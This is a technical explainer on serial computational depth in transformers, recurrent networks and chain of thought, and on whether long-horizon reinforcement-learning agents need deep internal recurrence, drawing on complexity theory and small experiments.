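# Serial depth and long-horizon reinforcement learning: do long tasks need models that compute deeply inside?

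## What serial depth is and what is in dispute

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in a computation in which each operation depends on the result of the one before. It sets a minimum time for the computation, however many processors share the work. The idea comes from the theory of parallel computing, and researchers now use it in arguments about neural networks, particularly agents, which are systems that take many actions towards a distant goal. Agents are often trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. Most current agents run on transformers, which do a great deal of work in parallel and comparatively little in sequence. Researchers disagree about whether this handicaps agents on long tasks.

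### Depth, work and size

A computation can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for every operation and an arrow from each operation to the ones that use its result. Its serial depth is the length of the longest path along the arrows, which exists because the arrows never form a loop. Keiblinger (2025) calls this "true depth" in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*.

The same answer can come from graphs of different depth. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes a chain of seven additions, so the depth is seven. Adding them in pairs (four additions at once, then two, then one) also takes seven additions, but the depth is only three. A claim about the depth a function requires must therefore be about the shallowest way to compute it. For this reason, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define the depth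 of a network as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function. They cap the circuit's size at a polynomial in the number of parameters, because otherwise a giant lookup table could compute any function at shallow depth. Finding the minimum is infeasible for a large network, so they calculate an upper bound from the network as built.

Their small example has one input number, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. A hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. Each addition can combine only two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two steps. The longest path has 2 steps in the first hidden layer, 4 in the second and 3 in the output, for a total of 9.

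That network has 24 weights and performs 47 operations. Doubling the width of both hidden layers gives 80 weights and 159 operations, but the depth only rises from 9 to 11. Running the original middle layer twice keeps the 24 weights but raises the operations to 79 and the depth to 13. Parameter count and total computation, the usual measures of a model's size, are therefore poor guides to its depth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack, because each blank in the hard puzzle can be filled only after others have been.

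### Where a model can get its depth

A transformer passes a sequence of tokens (pieces of text or, for an agent, encoded observations) through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position use information from the positions before it, and the layer processes all positions at the same time. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and in a language model it yields one token. A longer input adds a lot of parallel computation to the pass but very little depth. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth at no more than 11,322 + 20 log₂ T elementary steps for T tokens. This bound is 11,662 steps at the maximum length of about 128,000 tokens, and each doubling of the input adds 20 steps to it.

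The LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design, keeps a hidden state, which is a fixed-size list of numbers. At every time step it computes a new state from the old state and the new observation: hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). This is recurrence over time. The function g is nonlinear, so in general nothing can compute the fourth state until the third exists, and the depth grows with the length of the sequence. Mamba and its relatives also carry a state, but their update is linear in that state. Linear updates can be regrouped in pairs like the eight additions above, so these models are still shallow. Keiblinger calls an architecture "recurrence-complete" if it can represent any update of the state from earlier states and the current input, which neither Mamba nor the transformer can do.

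Looping, or recurrence over depth, means applying the same layers several times to the same input before the model answers. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) trains a transformer that repeats one shared block for more than 20 rounds. Running time grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but extra rounds don't add parameters, increase peak memory or produce text. A looped model can run more steps on input it already has, whereas an LSTM gets deeper only as new input arrives.

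A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes as tokens and then reads back. In an ordinary transformer, information from later layers can reach earlier layers only through these tokens, which the next forward pass takes as input. Each token carries little information. Gemma 3, for example, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token carries at most 18 bits. People can also read the tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the greatest serial depth a model can reach between two points that people can read, so a readable chain of thought adds a great deal of serial depth but almost no opaque depth.

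Agents can also write things down without a formal chain of thought. In *AgentMem* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, each call to a vision-language model reads records from earlier calls and writes new ones, such as an image showing an object's colour before something hid the object. The recurrence runs through these records, without an added recurrent network.

### Ten thousand observations

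Suppose an agent has received 10,000 observations and must choose an action. The table gives the longest path to that action in three cases.

| Model | Longest path from the first observation | Longest path from the newest observation | Longest path in elementary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-layer transformer | 60 layers | 60 layers | about 11,000 |
| One-layer LSTM | 10,000 updates | 1 update | about 170,000 |
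| The same transformer after writing 1,000 tokens | 60,060 layers | 60,060 layers | about 11 million |

The figure of 60,060 comes from 1,000 forward passes for the written tokens and one more for the action, at 60 layers each. The last column converts layers and updates into elementary steps by the counting rules above, assuming about 190 steps per transformer layer, roughly the figure for Gemma 3 27B, and about 17 per update for an LSTM with a state of 1,024 numbers. The LSTM is 167 times as deep as the transformer that writes nothing when counted in layers and updates, but only about 15 times as deep in elementary steps, because a transformer layer takes many more steps than an LSTM update.

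The LSTM can apply 10,000 successive updates to its first observation, but only one to the newest before the agent acts. If the hard part of the decision arrives with the newest observation, such as a chess position the agent has never seen, the LSTM can do less serial computation on it than the plain transformer.

Stacking LSTM layers increases serial depth. The longest path is about the number of layers plus the number of observations, because the second layer can process the first observation while the first layer processes the second. Liu and colleagues' figure of 96n sequential steps for a 96-layer recurrent network with n inputs is therefore too high. In this example, with 10,000 observations, a 60-layer LSTM would reach 10,059 sequential updates, not 600,000, and the newest observation would pass through only 60.

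All of these numbers are capacities. A network with a path of 10,000 updates may make poor use of it, and the task may not need it. For example, counting the red observations among the 10,000 takes only 14 rounds of pairwise addition.

### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the function that maps its observations so far to its next action. For the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward at each step. The agent tries to maximise the expected return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

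"Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, so an agent that sees the whole state needs no memory. Most practical agents see only part of the state, which is called partial observation. Keiblinger gives the example of a coding agent that sees changes to a file system but never a full copy, and that runs commands whose side effects may not appear on the screen. Such an agent has to reconstruct the current state from a long record of changes, which makes recurrence over time attractive.

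The horizon is the number of actions between the start of a task and its goal or reward. The adjective "long-horizon" is looser, and people use it for at least three properties:

- Many actions. *C-World* (2026), an environment for agents that operate computers, applies the word to tasks with many interdependent sub-goals spread over dozens of steps.
- Delayed reward. The pay-off comes long after the choice that earned it, so it is hard to learn which choice that was.
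- Much serial computation behind a single decision.

A task can have any one of these without the other two. A robot that follows painted arrows through 10,000 crossings, earning a point for each correct turn, takes many actions, but its rewards are immediate and each turn requires little computation. An agent that picks one of two envelopes and finds out a year later which held the money acts only once, but its reward is delayed. Learning from that reward is slow, though the learned policy is trivial to run. A third agent sees a tangled diagram of 10,000 logic gates with their inputs, and is paid immediately if it presses the left button when the final output is 1 or the right button when it is 0. It acts only once and its reward isn't delayed, but choosing the correct button may require a chain of thousands of dependent steps.

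A task can also have both properties. Liu and colleagues construct a family of decision problems in which the agent first commits to one of two logic circuits, then selects one gate per time step, and receives a reward only at the end. The later steps allow many actions, but it is the opening choice that requires serial computation.

Success on tasks with thousands of actions is therefore weak evidence about how much serial computation a policy can do for one decision. The agent may never have faced a decision that needed much. It may also have spread a computation over many steps, doing a little at each one and keeping notes in between.

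### The complexity classes

Theorists define "needs serial computation" by how the resources a problem requires grow with the size n of its input. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. Theorists model parallel computers as circuits of logic gates, where the number of gates represents the amount of hardware and the depth represents the running time. A problem counts as parallel if circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth (at most a fixed power of log n) can solve it. For an input of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400, both far smaller than a million. A problem is inherently serial if no such circuits can solve it in general.

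TC0 is a much smaller class. It contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Because all these gates can take any number of inputs, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can have constant depth in this theory. The Gemma count allows two inputs per operation, so it grows slowly with the length of the text. Several proofs show that a single forward pass of such a transformer falls within TC0, under suitable assumptions about numerical precision.

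Calling a problem inherently serial is a far stronger claim than saying that a transformer can't solve it in one forward pass, because there is a good deal of room between TC0 and the inherently serial problems. Suppose someone rearranges five cups 10,000 times, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. Each rearrangement acts on the result of the last, but any two successive rearrangements can be combined into one, so merging them in pairs gives the answer in 14 rounds. The depth needed grows only logarithmically with the number of rearrangements, which makes the problem parallel. Theorists nevertheless believe that it lies outside TC0. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every length in one pass.

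The best candidates for inherently serial problems are the P-complete ones. These are the hardest problems in P, in the sense that every other problem in P can be translated into any of them with little computation, so a fast parallel method for one would give a fast parallel method for all. The task with the logic gates and the two buttons, known as the circuit value problem, is the standard example. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning in Markov decision processes is also P-complete.

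P-complete problems are believed, but not proven, to be inherently serial. Liu and colleagues state this assumption and accept that their distinction would no longer hold if someone disproved it. Few theorists expect a disproof, but open questions in this field no longer stay open for long. Aaronson (2026), writing on 25 November in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and judges that a proof of P ≠ NP itself "is not far".

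The classes also describe worst cases over inputs of unlimited size, so they do not show whether a particular 60-layer network can handle the 10,000-observation inputs of a particular job. Liu and colleagues grant that a problem may be serial in general while a parallel method solves most of the instances that arise in practice, or gives approximate answers good enough to be useful.

### The question in dispute

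There are four main positions on whether an agent that plans and acts over long horizons needs a network that can carry out long serial computations internally.

Liu and colleagues argue that parallel computation cannot replace serial steps. They say that progress in reasoning, simulating physical systems and making sequential decisions requires longer chains of dependent computation, not just wider networks. They count recurrence over time, repeated layers and chain of thought as ways to provide these chains.

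Keiblinger thinks the serial steps must run in a recurrent state, because an agent has to combine a long stream of partial observations into a correct picture of its situation before it can write anything useful about it. He allows that text can hold some of the state, but thinks the agent still needs to aggregate the stream properly when it makes a decision.

Others answer that a model can write the steps down. The theory in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) holds that a transformer does all its serial work in its chain of thought, since the final answer comes from a single shallow pass over what the chain contains. The paper's experiments test small transformers on problems from the same mathematical family as the five cups. The models were right at every input length when they had the chain, but their accuracy fell to chance when it was erased.

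The remaining position is that learned shortcuts are enough. Training may be very long and serial, but the resulting policy can be fast, and it only has to handle the situations the agent actually meets. Liu and colleagues list a similar way around their own theorem, in which a slow serial learning process could discover the right policy and compression could then make it quick to run. They therefore disagree with proponents of shortcuts about how often real tasks resemble the worst case, which a worst-case theorem can't settle. Keiblinger's disagreement with advocates of written steps is easier to test, because the two sides expect different results from a transformer that processes a long stream of partial observations with no limit on how much it writes.

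## The argument that parallel computation cannot replace serial steps

The formal argument for serial computation starts with *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, in which Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a constant-depth circuit can reproduce everything a transformer does in one forward pass, however long the input is. Liu and colleagues extended the argument to parallel computation in general and to the choice of actions.

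### Why one forward pass stays shallow

Merrill and Sabharwal assume "log precision", which means that for an input of n tokens, whatever the network holds at each position must fit in c log₂ n bits, for some constant c. That is enough to store a position in the text but not the whole text. Real networks use a fixed number of bits, so they meet the condition once the input is long enough.

Log precision keeps lookup tables to a polynomial size. A function of c log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit can have a separate AND gate to detect each one. For each output bit, an OR gate combines the AND gates for the inputs on which that bit should be 1. With NOT gates at the bottom, the circuit has depth 3. For 1,000 tokens and c = 2, the table has about a million rows, but the circuit's depth is still 3.

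The other ingredient is addition. Majority gates can add n numbers in some constant depth, call it s, which AND, OR and NOT gates can't do on their own. The circuit for one transformer layer then works as follows:

1. For every pair of positions, a table computes an attention score, which sets how much one position takes from the other (depth 3).
2. For every position, an adding circuit totals the n scores (depth s).
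3. A table divides each score by the total and multiplies it by the information at the other position (depth 3).
4. An adding circuit sums the n products (depth s).
5. A table applies the rest of the layer to the result (depth 3).

Each step happens at all positions at once, so a layer adds 9 + 2s levels. Reading the input adds another 3, so a transformer with d layers has a total depth of 3 + (9 + 2s)d, which does not depend on the input length n. A 60-layer transformer has 543 + 120s levels whether it reads a hundred tokens or a million, and only the number of gates grows. This is why log-precision transformers fall within TC0.

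If TC0 differs from P, no such transformer can, in one pass, solve every system of linear equations exactly or determine, for every set of simple if-then rules, whether the set is consistent. The proof does not cover models that use chain of thought, because they read back their own output.

### How far the limit extends

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit comes from parallelism more than from anything specific to transformers. TC0 is roughly the set of problems that a machine with enough processors can solve in constant time, and the transformer's designers built it to run that way. Training at massive scale depends on the same parallelism. They therefore speculate that any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will have similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff. They also suggest that the limits may help learning by narrowing the range of functions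 a model can pick up, though they have no evidence for this.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares what different linear RNNs can compute and how well they parallelize. Mamba, whose state update is linear, stays inside TC0. But two newer linear designs, DeltaNet and RWKV-7, can solve the five-cups problem and multiply long sequences of 3×3 matrices, both of which theorists believe to lie outside TC0. Merrill and colleagues estimate that this increases parallel running time by a factor of about three for inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens. So a model can leave TC0 while staying nearly as parallel as a transformer. The gain in serial depth is limited, though, because everything a linear recurrent network can compute still has a circuit of depth only slightly greater than log n.

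Nonlinear recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, can solve P-complete problems, but only if the numbers in their state may grow to a polynomial number of bits. With log precision, circuits of depth proportional to (log n)² can compute anything these networks can. As with the cups, this is because the state has few possible values. A state of c log₂ n bits has only nᶜ, so for each observation a table can list which new state follows each old one, and any two successive tables can be merged into one. By the strict definition, then, even an LSTM with log precision does only parallel computation. But nobody could use this shortcut on a real LSTM, because a state of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers has 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible values, and the table would need more rows than anyone could store.

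Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on a path-following task. Each node of a graph has at most one outgoing edge, the edges arrive in order, and the model must determine whether a path leads from one given node to another. A nonlinear recurrent network only has to keep track of the current node. All the models, including the transformer, did well on graphs of up to 100 nodes, the sizes they had trained on. On graphs of up to 300 nodes, only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed close to perfect. These results fit the theory, which predicted which model would generalise to longer inputs but did not predict that any would fail at the trained lengths.

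### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues' Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that AI progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

They define inherently serial problems using a series of circuit classes. A problem is in TCⁱ if it can be solved by circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to (log n)ⁱ, with the same gates as TC0. Problems in TC, the union of these classes, are parallel, and all others are inherently serial.

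This definition of parallel is much broader than an engineer's. It includes problems that need a circuit of depth (log₂ n)⁵, which is about 3 million levels for an input of a million bits. Some problems outside P also count as inherently serial, although the main obstacle there is the amount of computation. Liu and colleagues say their hypothesis applies most directly to problems of practical difficulty, which they place inside P.

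Their standard example is the circuit value problem, the task with the logic gates and the two buttons. The obvious method is to order the gates so that each comes after the gates it depends on, then evaluate them one at a time. Each step is trivial, but nobody knows a general way to skip many of them. The problem is P-complete because circuits can simulate any program that runs in polynomial time. Each block of gates computes the contents of memory at one time step from the contents at the step before.

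Physical systems can have the same structure. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together by eight fixed rules about a cell and its two neighbours. Predicting one cell after n updates is P-complete. Colliding billiard balls can act as logic gates, so predicting the motion of many bodies is inherently serial too. For video prediction, Liu and colleagues add that a model that keeps track of every object needs only one small step to predict the next moment, but a model that has lost track of a hidden object must replay everything since the object was last visible. This qualification matters for agents.

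Mathematical question answering is also on the list, because school word problems resemble small arithmetic circuits. This is less convincing, since P-completeness depends on circuits of unlimited depth and a school word problem takes only a few steps.

The table below follows their classification of models, with an added column for what has to grow as the problem grows.

| Model and how it runs | Can it solve inherently serial problems? | What must grow with the problem |
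|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, transformer or Mamba, one pass | No | – |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | Yes | Updates, and the bits in the state |
| Repeated layers | Yes | Number of repeats |
| Chain of thought | Yes | Number of written tokens |
| Diffusion model built on a TC0 network | No | – |

A transformer can solve inherently serial problems if the number of forward passes grows in proportion to the input size, but not if that number is fixed. Looping a block a fixed number of times doesn't help, because it only makes a deeper network whose depth is still constant.

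Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many successive steps, but Liu and colleagues prove that this procedure is not inherently serial, at least for well-trained models whose output does not grow in dimension. Such a model gets close enough to the right answer in a constant number of steps, so a constant-depth circuit can replace the whole procedure.

### A forced choice between two circuits

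Liu and colleagues prove that in some environments an agent needs serial computation to act well, which the arguments above don't show. Their theorem uses circuits made only of AND and OR gates, in which each gate feeds only gates of the other type. The depth of a gate is the length of the longest path to it from an input, and the "depth-of-1" of a circuit is the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1.

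Here is a circuit with five gates and the inputs a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0:

| Gate | Inputs | Depth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a OR b | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | b OR d | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | gate 1 AND c | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | gate 3 OR d | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | gate 4 AND gate 2 | 4 | 0 |

Gate 5 is the deepest but outputs 0, so the depth-of-1 is 3. If c were 0, gates 3 and 4 would also output 0, and the depth-of-1 would drop to 1.

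The agent sees this circuit beside a plain chain of k alternating gates with 1 as its input. Every gate in the chain outputs 1, so the chain's depth-of-1 is simply k. An episode goes like this:

1. The agent selects one gate from either the circuit or the chain, and the environment removes the other.
2. At each later step it may select one more gate from what remains. It has enough steps to select them all.
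3. At the end, if every selected gate outputs 1, the reward is the depth of the deepest one. If any selected gate outputs 0, the reward is zero.

If the alternative is a chain of 2 gates, the agent should choose the circuit, which gives a reward of 3. If c were 0, the circuit would give only 1, so the agent should choose the chain and get 2. To choose correctly, the agent has to know how far the signal travels up the circuit. This is easy to see with five gates, but with thousands of levels there is no known way to find out without following the signal through most of them.

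Suppose a parallel policy always earns at least a fixed fraction ε of the best possible reward. Liu and colleagues show how to convert it into a parallel method for estimating the depth-of-1 of any circuit. The method pairs a circuit of n gates with chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the first power of two that is at least n. It then computes the policy's first move in all these environments at once. A circuit with a million gates needs only 21 environments.

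Let D be the length of the longest chain against which the policy still picks the circuit. The chain would have paid D, so the circuit must pay at least εD. Against the chain of length 2D the policy picks the chain, so 2D must be at least ε times what the circuit would have paid. Together these give

εD ≤ depth-of-1 ≤ 2D/ε.

In the example, an optimal policy (ε = 1) picks the circuit over chains of 1 and 2 gates, but picks the chain over the circuit when the chain has 4 or 8 gates. So D is 2, and the depth-of-1 must lie between 2 and 4, as it does. Quick separate checks handle policies that never switch and circuits in which every gate outputs 0. The printed proof has an index backwards in the step that obtains the estimate, so an optimal policy would give the same answer for every circuit of a given size. Taking the longest chain, as above, fixes this error.

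The last step uses a 1988 theorem by Kirousis and Spirakis that estimating the depth-of-1 is P-complete, even to within a constant factor. The parallel policy would therefore put every problem in P into TC, so no such policy exists if TC differs from P. In that case, for any parallel policy and any fraction, however small, the policy earns less than that fraction of the best reward in some environment of this kind. The same is true of parallel value functions, which estimate how much reward an agent can still earn from a given state.

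This result is stronger than one about exact optimality alone, because rough answers to many hard problems are easy to compute. Linear programming is also P-complete even to approximate. Liu and colleagues conjecture that inherent seriality is fairly common in reinforcement learning.

Once the agent has committed to the circuit, though, a very shallow policy can collect the full reward. It starts with a bottom gate that the inputs switch on, and at each step it adds any gate that must output 1 given the inputs and the gates already selected. The selected gates serve as its memory, much as written tokens do for a language model. If the agent could work through the circuit this way before committing, a shallow network could make the right choice. The theorem is therefore about irrevocable decisions that an agent must make before it can use the environment to work anything out.

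### Planning when the rules are known

Theorists linked sequential decisions to serial computation long before transformers. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that computing the best policy from a full description of an environment is P-complete, whether the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, forever with discounted rewards, or forever to minimize its average cost.

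A circuit of AND and OR gates, treated as a decision problem, shows where the difficulty comes from. Each gate is a state. At an OR gate the agent chooses which input to move to, and at an AND gate the choice is random. The agent wins if it ends at a circuit input with the value 1. It can guarantee a win only if the circuit outputs 1, so finding the best policy also solves the circuit value problem.

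Without chance, the problem becomes easy to parallelize, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed, because a plan is then just a path through the states. A table of the best one-step paths between all pairs of states can be used to compute a table of the best two-step paths, which in turn gives the best four-step paths. Each round doubles the path length, so a plan of 10,000 steps takes about 14 rounds. Many actions and delayed rewards therefore do not by themselves make planning serial.

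The two-circuit environment also contains no chance, but the choice in it is inherently serial. The two results are consistent because they are based on different measures of problem size. The 1987 analysis starts from a list of every state. In the two-circuit environment, a state is a set of selected gates, so a circuit with 100 gates has about 10³⁰ states, too many to list. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, found that the difficulty of such problems ranges from highly parallelizable to exponential space, depending on the type of policy and how the process is described.

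Two things limit what the 1987 result implies for trained agents. First, it concerns the computation needed to find a policy, which a training run can do slowly beforehand, not the computation the finished policy needs at each step. Second, it assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that when the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Theorists expect such problems to take exponential time. Most practical agents see only part of the state, so in general they cannot act exactly optimally, however deep their networks are.

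### What the theorem leaves open

The argument depends on the unproven assumption that TC differs from P, and widely held assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain search problems take. As a result, he lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not settle whether TC differs from P. None of the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of what an OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, settles it either. Even if TC equals P, the parallel methods might be far too large to run.

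A more serious weakness is that the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't establish how large a circuit must be before a given policy fails on it. The limit on transformers has the same weakness, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that practical transformers may solve hard problems easily when the input is small. They also construct a transformer with 2d layers that evaluates any circuit of d levels, so 60 layers are enough for 30 levels, however many gates each level contains. Training might not find the weights this requires, but the construction means that someone who wants to show that a particular agent is too shallow must first show that its decisions involve chains of steps longer than its network can handle.

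Liu and colleagues list several ways around the theorem, the most important of which is for a slow learner to compress what it found into a fast policy. The theorem allows this because it covers only circuits that a program with very little memory can write down for each input size. This condition prevents a long computation from being hidden in the circuit's design, but training more or less hides a long computation in the weights.

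How much this helps depends on what varies between episodes. An agent that always faced the same circuit with the same inputs could memorise the right opening move. The policy in the theorem has to read a new circuit each time and be right for all of them. Compression can succeed there only if a small, shallow network with the right behaviour exists at every input size, and theorists generally doubt that one does, though they haven't proved this either. Real tasks are somewhere in between: a coding agent meets new programs every day, but the programs have a lot in common.

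Designers can also accept a policy that fails badly in rare cases. The theorem doesn't establish how rare these cases are, so learned shortcuts could still work most of the time. Or designers can give the policy the serial computation that the argument implies it needs, for example by having it simulate the environment before each action.

In support, Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which programs played the board game Hex better when they searched more positions before moving. But a larger search adds total computation as well as serial steps, so this result doesn't show which one helped. They also cite tests on mathematics problems, which are more relevant because the token budget was held fixed. Language models did better when they wrote one longer chain of reasoning than when they wrote several shorter ones and took a majority vote.

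The theory covers only trained, frozen models. Liu and colleagues say they tried and failed to prove something similar about training. They also call for tests that vary the ratio of serial to parallel computation on real tasks, since neither their theorem nor the 1987 result can measure how serial those tasks are.

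## The argument that agents need recurrence over time

In October 2025, Keiblinger, a researcher at the AI company Prime Intellect, argued for recurrence over time. He thinks models should use attention to process each observation and a recurrent network to combine the observations across time.

### Recurrence-completeness

The central concept comes from Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent*. In Keiblinger's version, an architecture is recurrence-complete if it can represent every update of the form

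hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₂, …, hₜ₋ₖ, xₜ).

Each h is a hidden state, xₜ is the newest observation, and g can be any function. Some choices of g are easy to parallelize. For example, g(h, x) = h + x gives a running total. Because addition is associative (the grouping of the terms does not affect the result), a pairwise method called a parallel scan can compute all the totals quickly. A recurrence-complete architecture must also represent updates that can't be regrouped.

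Zhang and colleagues use the Fibonacci numbers to explain why a model has to carry its whole state forward. Each number is the sum of the two before it, so anyone who knows the last two can find the next with one addition. But someone who has kept only each number's answer to "is this number above 1,000?" may have to start over.

Keiblinger classifies the LSTM as recurrence-complete, along with a transformer whose final layer feeds into its first layer at the next time step. The architectures Keiblinger lists as not recurrence-complete include the ordinary transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet, and versions of the LSTM that designers made parallelizable by removing the dependence on the previous state. An architecture that isn't recurrence-complete can still track some kinds of state very well. DeltaNet, for example, can solve the five-cups problem.

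### The proof and its black box

Keiblinger's proof that a fully parallelizable model cannot be recurrence-complete uses the graph of the computation:

1. Choose an update g for which a different state at time t can lead to a different state at time t + 1.
2. If no path of arrows led from hₜ to hₜ₊₁, the network would be computing hₜ₊₁ without using hₜ, and a change in hₜ could not affect it. That contradicts step 1.
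3. So a path leads from h₀ to h₁, from h₁ to h₂ and so on up to hₙ. It has at least n steps.
4. The depth of a parallelizable model grows more slowly than n, so for long enough inputs the model has no room for this path.

The same reasoning applies to training. Backpropagation through time computes how the loss depends on each state, starting from the last. The result for time t depends on the result for time t + 1 and on hₜ, so this chain also has n steps. Zhang and colleagues call the trade-off "No Free Lunch for Parallelism".

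Step 2 needs a further assumption, because a result can depend on an earlier value without that value having to be computed. For example, the total of eight numbers changes whenever the total of the first seven does, but adding the numbers in pairs gives the total of eight without ever computing the total of the first seven. Keiblinger rules out such shortcuts by treating g as a black box, so that the only way to learn what g does to a state is to run it on that state. With this assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately. He acknowledges that the result concerns the worst case, and that some updates need only about log n steps.

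If g's state has few possible values, merging tables in pairs avoids the long chain even when g is a black box. A real network's update is also not a black box, because anyone with the weights can look for a faster way to compute the result of many updates. Proving that no faster way exists for some quickly computable g would also prove that P contains inherently serial problems. Liu and colleagues' theorem depends on that unproven assumption, and Keiblinger's proof doesn't remove the need for it.

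An LSTM of fixed size doesn't meet the definition either. One with 256 numbers in its state can represent only some updates, and the architecture counts as complete only if we assume its state can grow without limit. In practice, both kinds of network can represent and learn only some updates, and we need experiments to find out which.

### Where a fixed stack of layers should lose track

Keiblinger calls a task "input-length proportional" if making sense of the input takes a number of dependent steps proportional to the input's length. He includes tasks that have a parallel solution so brittle that a network is unlikely to learn it, so the term covers limits on what networks learn as well as on what they can represent.

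On such a task, he predicts that a model with L layers will lose track when

number of dependent steps > c × L,

where the constant c depends on the architecture and the task. He calls this point "input aggregation criticality". If each layer could manage two steps, a 60-layer model would lose track after 120. He adds that if there is any chance at all of needing information that lies at the end of a long chain, an agent that runs for long enough will eventually pass the limit.

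He doesn't derive c for any model, so he can't say in advance where a particular one will fail. But his theory predicts that accuracy will fall as tasks get longer and that extra layers will delay the fall.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes how this could happen inside a transformer. Information moves only upwards through the layers. If a model works out the current state in layer 6, the first six layers at the next token cannot use the result, so the model has to compute the next state in layer 7 or higher. Each update pushes the state further up until no layers are left. Looping the layers makes the stack taller, but information still moves only upwards, so looping only postpones the problem.

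Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a man who takes the day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank and then, when asked whether the man would find an ATM there, said it was highly likely. They note that newer models are much less prone to this mistake.

They also explain why transformers do so well despite the limit. Some series of n updates can be computed in a single step, or in about log n layers. A state often has separate parts, such as the locations of two people, which a model can update independently. A transformer can also often retrieve an earlier fact when it becomes relevant, whereas an LSTM has to store it, perhaps for 10,000 steps. The limit still matters when the agent needs a fact that was never in its input and that it can infer only through a long chain of updates.

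### A coding agent that sees only changes

Keiblinger's main example of such a case is the coding agent that never sees a full copy of its files. If δₜ is the t-th change and Sₜ is the state of the files after it, then

S₀ = empty, Sₜ = sideeffect(apply(Sₜ₋₁, δₜ)).

Here "apply" makes the edit, and "sideeffect" stands for a command's unseen effects on the files.

He accepts that edits alone are often no problem, because a program can apply many of them in parallel. Side effects are harder. Suppose the agent changes a setting, runs a clean-up script that deletes certain files if the setting is on, and then runs a build script that behaves differently if those files are missing. If neither script prints anything, the agent has to work through the events one after another to know what is on the disk.

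He concedes that an agent can get around this by printing the file, but objects that it then sees only the current code and not how the code developed. He gives no figures for how often real coding sessions contain long chains of unseen effects. Such chains may be uncommon, since many commands touch only a few files, and a chain is long only if each effect depends on the one before.

### Programs with forward jumps

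Keiblinger generated small programs made of labelled blocks to test how soon models lose track. Each block does some arithmetic on a few registers (named stores for numbers), then jumps to one of two later blocks, depending on whether a register holds zero. Because jumps only go forward, no block runs twice. About half of the code never runs. Each program halts in state A or B, with roughly equal chances, and the model predicts which from the program's text.

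A program's "depth" is its number of blocks. He generated 8,000 programs for each depth up to a chosen maximum, hoping that what a model learned from short programs would carry over to long ones. The table shows the best accuracy he reports on programs the models had not trained on. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Maximum depth 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 82% (6 layers) | 68% (6 layers) | – | – | – |
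| Mamba | 98% (8 layers) | 95% (14 layers) | 88% (16 layers) | – | – |
| LSTM, one layer | 96% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 86% |

Mamba's results follow the predicted pattern. With 8 layers, its accuracy falls from 98% at a maximum depth of 4 to 91% at 8 and 83% at 16. Doubling the layers raises accuracy at depth 16 to 88%, still well below the 95% of a single LSTM layer.

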